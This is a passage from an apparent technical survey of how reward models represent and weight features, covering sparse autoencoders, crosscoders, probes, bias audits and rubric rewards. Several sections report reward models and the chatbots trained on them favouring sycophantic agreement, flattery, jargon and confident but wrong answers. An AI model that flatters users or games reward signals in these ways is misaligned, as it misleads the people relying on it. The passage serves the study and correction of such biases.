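Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's public preference data. They trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features at each of six layers and examined the 2,000 pairs in which the scores of the chosen and rejected answers differed most. To avoid removing every feature, they used the gradient of the score to estimate each feature's effect, then removed the 300 with the largest estimated effects one at a time.

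The table shows what happened when they wrote test answers containing some of these features and then removed the features from the hidden state.

| Content of the answer | Effect on the score | Result of removing the features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | The score rose wherever the feature was active, in one case from 4.79 to 6.02 |
| Repeated text | Lower | The gap narrowed, mainly for exact repeats |
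| Web addresses | Lower, with made-up addresses scoring below an irrelevant fact about Paris | The gap remained after removal of the five strongest features |
| "Thank you. No problem!" added to a correct answer | Higher | The score returned to its original level for one wording of the answer but not for another |
| Conceding an error to the user | Higher | The score fell, but not to its original level |

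The score clearly depended on these features, but they did not account for all the differences in score, and Riggs and Brinkmann did not calculate the share left unexplained. Part of the problem is that a dictionary can split one property among several features. For example, one feature responded to repeated text and another to the punctuation after it. The test answers also differed in other ways that affected the score, such as whether they ended with a full stop. Features for famous names and films seemed important in the original pairs, but adding names or films to new answers did not change the score as expected.

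Some of these features lower the score because the text they respond to is more common in rejected answers in the training data. In a comment on the post, a reader counted the pairs in which only one answer contained a given phrase. The start of a web address appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. If a Bradley–Terry model were fitted to each phrase's counts, with the phrase's presence as its only feature, the weight would be ln(199/940), or about −1.55, for web addresses and about −0.33 for "I don't know". The rise of 1.2 in the table is much larger than 0.33, but it comes from an example in which removal had an especially large effect.

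These results don't show where the features came from. The post suggests that most of them already existed after pretraining and that preference training only adjusted or recombined them, but it calls this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". All six dictionaries describe the reward model after training, with no dictionary for the original GPT-J to compare them with. The hypothesis is plausible for web addresses and polite phrases, which are common in ordinary text, but less obvious for qualities that matter mainly when judging answers. The reward model was also weak, and Riggs doubted that a modern one would rely on such crude features.

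### Safety features and the comparisons behind them

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a dictionary to find the comparisons that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on each reward model's hidden states, first with web text and then with the safety data. Each feature received the score

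s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

where a⁺ and a⁻ are its total activations on preferred and rejected answers, and C is the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features. If a feature has totals of 80 and 20, and C is 100, its score is 60/200, or 0.3. The constant prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how closely the features with the largest positive or negative scores were related to safety, and 32 received the top rating.

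The names describe the features only roughly. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's score of +0.59 means it was more active on the preferred answers. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the comparisons by how strongly each one favoured safe behaviour. They then reversed the labels of the top 5% and trained new reward models from the same Llama models. The table shows the RewardBench safety and chat scores for these models and for models trained after other reversals.

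| Reversed labels | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% selected by differences in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, reduced the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Feedback therefore strongly and specifically influenced how the reward models scored safety. We would expect this if the Llama models already represented safety and the comparisons determined its weight, but the experiment doesn't rule out that training also changed the representation. It also doesn't show that the original reward model's score depended on the 32 features, because the researchers never removed them.

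They also tried to improve the data by discarding the comparisons that ranked lowest for safety. Removing 4% raised safety scores by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. These gains are modest, given that randomly reversing 0.5% of the labels also raised the smaller model's score by 0.9 points.

The dictionary worked much less well when Shi and colleagues trained it only on web text. With that dictionary, reversing 0.5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety score only to 91.1. A dictionary may therefore miss features that are rare in its training text, even if the reward model represents them. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) similarly argues that SARM and SparseRM produce features less specific to the preference data because their dictionaries are trained on general text.

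### Probing for six qualities

MRMBench, a benchmark by Huo and colleagues, uses probes to measure how well a reward model's hidden states represent harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, it trains a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and tests it on about 1,000 new ones. The easy version has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class in between.

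The table shows probe accuracy on the easy version for two reward models and the chat models they were built on.

| Quality | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
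| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 81.2 |

The chat models already did well on some of the qualities, and nearly every figure was higher for the reward models. It is unclear whether this difference is evidence that preference training makes features more readable, because the chat models may have had such training too. Huo and colleagues list them as baselines under their original names, but also describe the baselines as having been trained as reward models on preference data. The table could therefore show the chat models either before or after that training.

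Some of the probes may also have learned very little. Probes on five reward models, built on several different base models, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. The most likely explanation is that about 90.9% of the test answers belong to one class and these probes gave nearly every answer that label. If so, Mistral's rise from 85.2% to 90.9% doesn't show that its hidden states became more informative. The harmlessness result for the Llama-based model is harder to dismiss, because probes on two other reward models scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, so a probe apparently can't score well on it by always giving the same label.

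Huo and colleagues found that reward models with higher probe accuracy tended to produce better chatbots. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons each, and used each one to train the same chatbot. For every quality, the reward model's probe accuracy on the hard version correlated with the chatbot's win rate at above 0.8. But the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of data, and either could improve both the hidden states and the scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better representation of a quality caused the chatbots to improve.

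They also tried to identify which qualities a particular score relied on. They grouped the hidden states of labelled answers into clusters and measured how far a new answer's hidden state was from each cluster's centre. If it was close to the harmlessness clusters, for example, they concluded that the score relied on harmlessness. But this calculation leaves out the head's weights, so it can't show which qualities the score depends on. The distances may still help flag unusual answers. When the researchers discarded answers far from every centre during chatbot training, the win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

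### The same network before and after training

The most direct test of whether feedback creates features would be to compare a network's features before and after preference training. No published study seems to have used a single feature dictionary to compare both versions of an ordinary reward model. The closest studies compare chatbots, including some trained directly on preference comparisons.

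A dictionary trained on only one version is not enough, because it may have no entry for a feature that exists only in the other. The missing feature then ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over unrelated entries. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both versions. Each feature has a single activation for a given text but two directions, one for reconstructing each version's hidden state. If a feature exists only after training, its direction for the earlier version should have a length near zero. Researchers usually compare the lengths with

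Δ = ½ × [1 + (L_after − L_before) / max(L_after, L_before)]

which is 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a feature found only after training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this measure can produce many false discoveries. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, and a standard crosscoder flagged 3,176 features as new. For each of these features, they calculated the scaling of its contribution that best fit each version's hidden states. Most of the features were also present before chat training. One cause of the errors was the standard crosscoder's penalty on the length of directions, which can shrink a weak feature's direction to zero. The crosscoder also sometimes used different dictionary entries for the same feature in the two versions.

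A crosscoder without this penalty gave far fewer false discoveries. The features it found only in the chat model responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions, among other things. About 40% of these features were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

These features also affected the chatbot's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the new crosscoder, added the top half to the earlier version's hidden states, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of answers, this halved the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. So chat training probably did add or substantially change some features. But chat training usually includes written examples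 as well as preference feedback, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. It compares the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a copy trained further with SimPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on preference comparisons. None of the 114,688 features in the crosscoder was unique to either version. For most features, Δ was between 0.3 and 0.6, which means the feature's direction was between 60% and 125% as long after SimPO as before.

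They then compared each version separately with the original pretrained model and found 113 features unique to the instruction-tuned version and 92 unique to the SimPO version, or about 0.1% of each dictionary. A language model sorted these features into categories, and the paper reports large changes between the two versions, including a 151.7% increase for instruction following and a 68.5% decrease for detecting made-up information. But the percentages for each category imply that instruction following went from only two features to four, and detecting made-up information went from four to one. Such small differences could easily come from chance variation in training the dictionaries.

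The direct comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that SimPO mostly adjusted existing features. But the crosscoder may have missed small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes fine-tuning can cause. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so earlier feedback may have created some of the features the two versions share.

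In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of preference training on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained with LoRA for a single pass through versions of the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how accurately a probe distinguished preferred from rejected answers at the best layer of each model.

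| Preference training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

Much of the information needed to tell preferred from rejected answers was readable by probes before preference training began. DPO made this information less readable in two models, while SimPO had almost no effect, even though both methods used the same comparisons and learning rate. The large gains with KTO are harder to interpret because KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and the probes for each method used that method's version of the data.

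Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders and found that every method kept most of the starting model's features. DPO rotated more of the shared features, while ORPO weakened many of them. However, about 95% of the dictionary entries were never active by the end of training, so the picture of these changes is rather coarse. The ORPO run on Llama also damaged the model badly, reducing its score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, so the changes in that run may not be typical of normal preference training. The researchers did not test whether any of the changed features affected behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests this for other pairs of models by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state and checking whether behaviour changes.

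Rotation and rescaling make it hard to decide what counts as a new feature. Suppose a reward model represents accuracy along the direction (1, 0) before training and along (0.6, 0.8) afterwards. A dictionary with only the old direction would capture 60% of the feature, and the rest would look like something training had added. But if the head's weights change from (2, 0) to (1.2, 1.6), an accurate answer still gets 2 points for accuracy. The length measure would class this feature as shared because both directions have length 1, whereas comparing their angles would show a large change.

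Rescaling causes the opposite error. If training makes a feature ten times stronger, its lengths might be 0.1 before and 1 after. This gives a Δ of 0.95, above the usual threshold of 0.9 for a new feature, even though the feature existed before training. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different texts.

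It is unclear how far the results for chatbots apply to ordinary reward models. A chatbot must still be able to write text after preference training, which limits how much its hidden states can change. An ordinary reward model has no text-prediction head, so its training could change the features much more.

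## Which attributes reward models respond to

Researchers can also audit a reward model without examining its internals. They choose an attribute of answers, such as length or flattery, and measure whether it affects the score. Comparing the scores with people's choices can suggest whether annotators favoured the attribute, whether the model exaggerated their preference, or whether the model's preference came from somewhere else. An audit of this kind can't show how the model represents the attribute.

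### Correlating and editing

The simpler kind of audit scores many existing answers and measures how the score correlates with an attribute. As with the two mitochondria answers described earlier, a correlation can't separate attributes that go together, such as length and coverage of the question. The stronger kind changes only the attribute in an answer and scores both versions, which directly tests whether the attribute is a used feature.

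In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how four reward models trained on the Skywork v0.2 preference data respond to five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add an attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. The reward models scored these two rewritten versions because rewriting also introduces incidental changes. For each attribute, the study also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority choice.

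Editing can also show that a model ignores a correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In that data, the word "never" raises the odds of a contradiction by a factor of 2.86. Edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten such cues and RoBERTa on six. These are text classifiers, not reward models, but as with the agency and communion leanings described earlier, different pretrained models came to use different features after training on the same data.

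How often a reward model scores one version of a response higher is not directly comparable to how often people choose that version. Suppose raters prefer a list to plain prose in 65.5% of pairs that differ only in format. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the list a reward ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, higher than the prose. It therefore scores the list higher in 100% of these pairs, even though it correctly predicts that raters will choose the list 65.5% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent judgements raises the human rate only to 72.5%. A high rate in the model's scores is therefore weak evidence that the model exaggerates a human preference, unless people mostly prefer the other version. The rate still matters in practice, because a chatbot trained on the scores learns to produce whichever version scores higher.

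### Formatting and length

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the edited pairs, reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and the people who judged these pairs preferred it about as often. The models and the people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs, the lowest figure for any attribute. The models had apparently learned a preference that people do have, at least for the short questions in this test.

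Research on length goes back further. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that length correlates with people's choices in preference datasets, and later researchers found the same correlation in many reward models. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, a much weaker preference than the one for lists.

The direction of the effect also varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, which should not affect how often a reward model prefers them. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but often chose correctly when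 it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded.

The developers of these newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. The older model also differs in size and architecture, so comparing it with the newer ones doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, the difference suggests that preference comparisons can determine the sign of the weight on length, a feature that any language model can presumably represent.

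### Jargon, vagueness and confident tone

Jargon is the best example of reward models exaggerating annotators' preferences. Annotators chose the answer with more jargon in only 54.4% of the training pairs where the amount differed. When an edit changed only the vocabulary, people liked jargon less than this figure suggests, but the reward models often preferred it and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. This is probably because technical terms often accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so the reward models learned to reward the terms when annotators wanted the expertise.

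The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, usually by preferring the vaguer answer. The source of this preference is less clear, because Bharadwaj and colleagues report no comparable tendency for annotators to choose vague answers. It may come from the base models, or from the way the answers were edited to make them vague. The paper defines vagueness as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones, so its vague answers also mention more topics, and the reward models may have been rewarding breadth.

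On average across the five attributes, an attribute's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. This difference can't be due only to the reward models' scores being more consistent than human choices, because the signs are opposite.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confident tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. Ideally, a reward model that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect one and finally a direct incorrect one. All five reward models they tested scored incorrect answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

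Fein and colleagues did not collect human choices for these pairs. In the Anthropic data from the previous section, "I don't know" appeared more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones, so annotators may have contributed to this bias. But refusing to guess is different from giving a correct answer cautiously, and a reward model that penalizes both has learned a broader rule than the annotators may have intended.

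### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure because agreeing with someone is often correct. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three public datasets and separated users' correct claims from their incorrect ones. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user. Its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

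| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference is modest, and much of it concerns claims the user was right about. In Chatbot Arena, however, people strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Its raters are users judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that such raters would favour agreement more than independent raters would, because they share the misconceptions in their prompts. The result fits this conjecture, though the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

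A reward model could become sycophantic even if its training data reward agreement only when it is appropriate. Agreement can be easier to recognise than truth, so if most users in the data are right, the model can use agreement as a proxy for truth, as length was a proxy for politeness in the earlier example.

Shapira and colleagues work out when human preferences lead to such a reward. If a Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, its average reward for agreeing answers minus its average reward for correcting ones equals the average log-odds that people choose agreement. This average can favour one kind of answer even when people choose the other more often. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds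 is −0.09, so the model gives correcting answers a slightly higher reward on average.

Researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy, and more so when there were more answers to choose from. On the other questions, it reduced sycophancy. The test doesn't show why the reward models favoured agreement, because some may have been unable to identify the correct answer. Scoring the same answers without the user's opinion in the prompt would help separate that inability from sycophancy.

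In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often than that. The language models tested as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it about 75–85% of the time. Sycophancy can therefore enter a reward model through preference labels from AI judges, even if human annotators don't favour it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common when the grading rules emphasised values such as empathy than when they played those values down.

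### Planting an attribute

Researchers can add an artificial attribute to answers to control how often it accompanies the better one, which nobody controls for natural attributes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. This is a stock opening that neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything, though they call it sycophantic phrasing.

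If the additions were independent, the prefix appeared only on the chosen answer in 64% of pairs and only on the rejected one in 4%. In a Bradley–Terry model with no other feature, the prefix would have a weight of ln 16, about 2.77. For testing, the researchers added the prefix to chosen and rejected answers at the same rate, 30%, so it no longer predicted which answer was chosen. The table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs. InfoRM and GoalRM are earlier methods for making reward models more robust, and CausalRM is the new method.

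| Reward model | Trained and tested without the prefix | Trained and tested with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1 | 62.2 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 |

The ordinary model's accuracy drops about as much as we would expect if it relied on the prefix whenever only one answer had it. When the prefix is added to each answer independently, 42% of the test pairs have it on only one answer. A model that always chose that answer would be right on half of those pairs. If it kept its usual accuracy on the rest, it would score about 62% overall. The ordinary model scored slightly lower, at 59.2%, so it may also have learned less about the content of the answers because the prefix already accounted for most of the training choices.

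CausalRM splits the hidden state into two parts and lets the reward head use only one. During training, a second head tries to predict people's choices from the other part, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The prefix did predict the training choices, so it would seem to belong in the part that the reward head can use, and it isn't obvious why the method should work against it. A penalty on how much information the reward head receives may be part of the explanation. InfoRM has a similar penalty without the split, and its accuracy fell by only 4.0 points.

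Comparisons can evidently give a large weight to a meaningless attribute, but this experiment doesn't show that feedback can create a feature. The prefix is a fixed string, and the researchers had already trained the starting model to begin most of its answers with it, so the feature was almost certainly readable before the first comparison.

### Feature imprint

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how training on HH-RLHF changed what a reward model rewards. They compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, both built on DeBERTa. One had learned from three datasets of summaries, web answers and instructions, and the other had learned from those datasets and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 attributes. For each reward model, the researchers then fitted

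score = baseline for the prompt + Σ β_τ × (1 if the text has attribute τ, otherwise 0)

The coefficient β_τ is the feature imprint of attribute τ. It estimates how much higher the reward model scores a text with the attribute than one without it, if their other labelled attributes are the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores span about 14 points, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model agreed with the human choices in HH-RLHF 74% of the time, up from 57% for the first, although it got 8% of pairs wrong that the first had got right.

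The comparisons therefore appear to have reversed the effect of harmlessness on the score. We would expect this if training changed the weight on a feature the model already had. But the first model was already a trained reward model, so the study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of feedback in general. The regression also measures only correlation, and its harmlessness label may have picked up other properties of refusals and cautious answers.

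In a smaller test, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style, and the second reward model's agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The model's odds of misranking a pair it had previously ranked correctly rose by 13% when the chosen text became less positive and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive.

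### Correcting a shortcut

The most direct correction is to add comparisons that separate the attribute from quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to include an unwanted attribute, kept the original chosen answers as the preferred ones, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the new pairs pushed them too far the other way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases in a particular reward model, then builds similar pairs to counter them, which improved three reward models on tests of bias.

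Fein and colleagues correct a trained model without retraining it. They average the final hidden states of answers with the attribute, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to get a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h before scoring it. If the reward head is linear with weights w, the corrected score is

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

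Removing the direction therefore amounts to putting new weights on the original features. This substantially reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer position, but worked poorly for sycophancy and for a preference for particular language models' writing styles. Those biases may involve several directions, or depend on context in a way that no fixed change of weights can correct.

Other methods change the training loss. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise any correlation between the reward and a list of attributes. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to nearly zero on a benchmark outside the training data, though editing those attributes might still change the score. The list also included creativity and helpfulness, which people presumably want. General accuracy improved slightly, with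 their Llama-3-8B model scoring 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the GRM model that protects its hidden states during training.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward relevance instead of penalising a list of shortcuts. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone, reasoning that padding and flattery reveal little about the question. Using the reconstruction error in reward training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A proper refusal of a harmful request can look irrelevant, so the researchers switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the human choice.

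*BiasReducer* tested edits for different attributes on five reward models. The most useful edits varied with both the model and the benchmark, so no single correction seems to suit every case.

### When one bias replaces another

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make a chatbot worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a strong reward model, minus a penalty for length:

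corrected reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The table shows the results without the penalty and with the strongest one, averaged over four runs each.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its expressed confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the damage would be easy to miss. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

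This can happen without any change in the weight on confidence. Suppose the reward model takes 0.5 points off an answer for a hedge of 12 tokens. With λ = 8, the length of the hedge lowers the score by another 0.96, so the total penalty is almost three times as large. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for the general effect, in which a correction suppresses one attribute and training pushes the chatbot towards others that correlate with it. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning or for mentioning more than one possibility, which may also have contributed to the large fall in trivia accuracy.

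A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people who described a personal conflict in which they were at fault, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the trained chatbots showed no significant increase in sycophancy.

Audits of the reward model alone can miss these effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or does harm, even if the measure uses the true reward. The outcome also depends on the chatbot being trained. Their proof uses the same corrected reward model to train four different starting chatbots. The audit results are identical in all four cases, but each chatbot has a different outcome.

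One published method adjusts reward model scores for length. Over a whole benchmark, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot's answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models tested all favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whichever direction that had been.

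To detect substitution, researchers have to train a chatbot on the corrected scores, or at least use them to select answers, and then measure the quality of the results and the attributes that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had all of this evidence. For twelve of them, researchers reported better chatbots but not the measurements that would show whether another bias had grown.

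## Reward models with named criteria

Engineers can also decide before training which properties a reward model scores, instead of correcting its biases afterwards. A person or a language model writes criteria such as accuracy and safety, a model scores each answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores. The criteria serve as the feature map φ, much like the hand-written feature lists in robotics. Unlike a car's speed, which a program can compute exactly, a criterion such as clarity needs a judge, usually a language model.

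### ArmoRM: rated attributes and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented an early design of this kind, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They point out that comparisons discard information, because a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, so they trained on the ratings themselves. They froze the backbone of an ordinary Llama-3 8B reward model and fitted a linear layer to predict ratings on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

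A second network, the gate, sets how much each attribute counts. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and a small one for requests for help with mathematics. Only the gate learns from comparisons, through the Bradley–Terry loss, while the backbone and the attribute scores stay fixed.

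Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights can't cancel that. The researchers therefore adjusted each score r_i before weighting it:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

Each λ_i was chosen so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. The two may still be correlated on other answers.

Each adjusted score is a linear function of the hidden state h, with some weight vector v_i. Apart from a constant, the reward for prompt x is therefore

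Σ g_i(x) (v_i · h) = (Σ g_i(x) v_i) · h

where g_i(x) is the gate's weight for attribute i. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is thus an ordinary linear head on a frozen backbone, and the gate only changes the head from prompt to prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. The original head evidently didn't use all the useful information in the hidden state, as *Multi-Head ProbeRM* also found with its five probes. But ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, and earlier preference training had already shaped its backbone, so its success doesn't show that naming attributes makes feature learning unnecessary.

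### A rubric as a reward

By 2025, researchers were training chatbots on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, often written for a single prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by a reference answer to each question.

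One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The table shows the rubric and how it would apply to two made-up answers. Answer A applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting the acidosis too quickly, but shows no calculation.

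| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows that the calculation gives 780 mEq, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | No | No |
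| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 1 | No | Yes |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, 23. Answer A gets 8/23, or 0.35, and answer B gets 10/23, or 0.43. The last criterion is a pitfall, which in the original rubric describes a failure and has a weight of −1. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with one value per category: 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With these values, answer A would score 0.32 and answer B 0.49.

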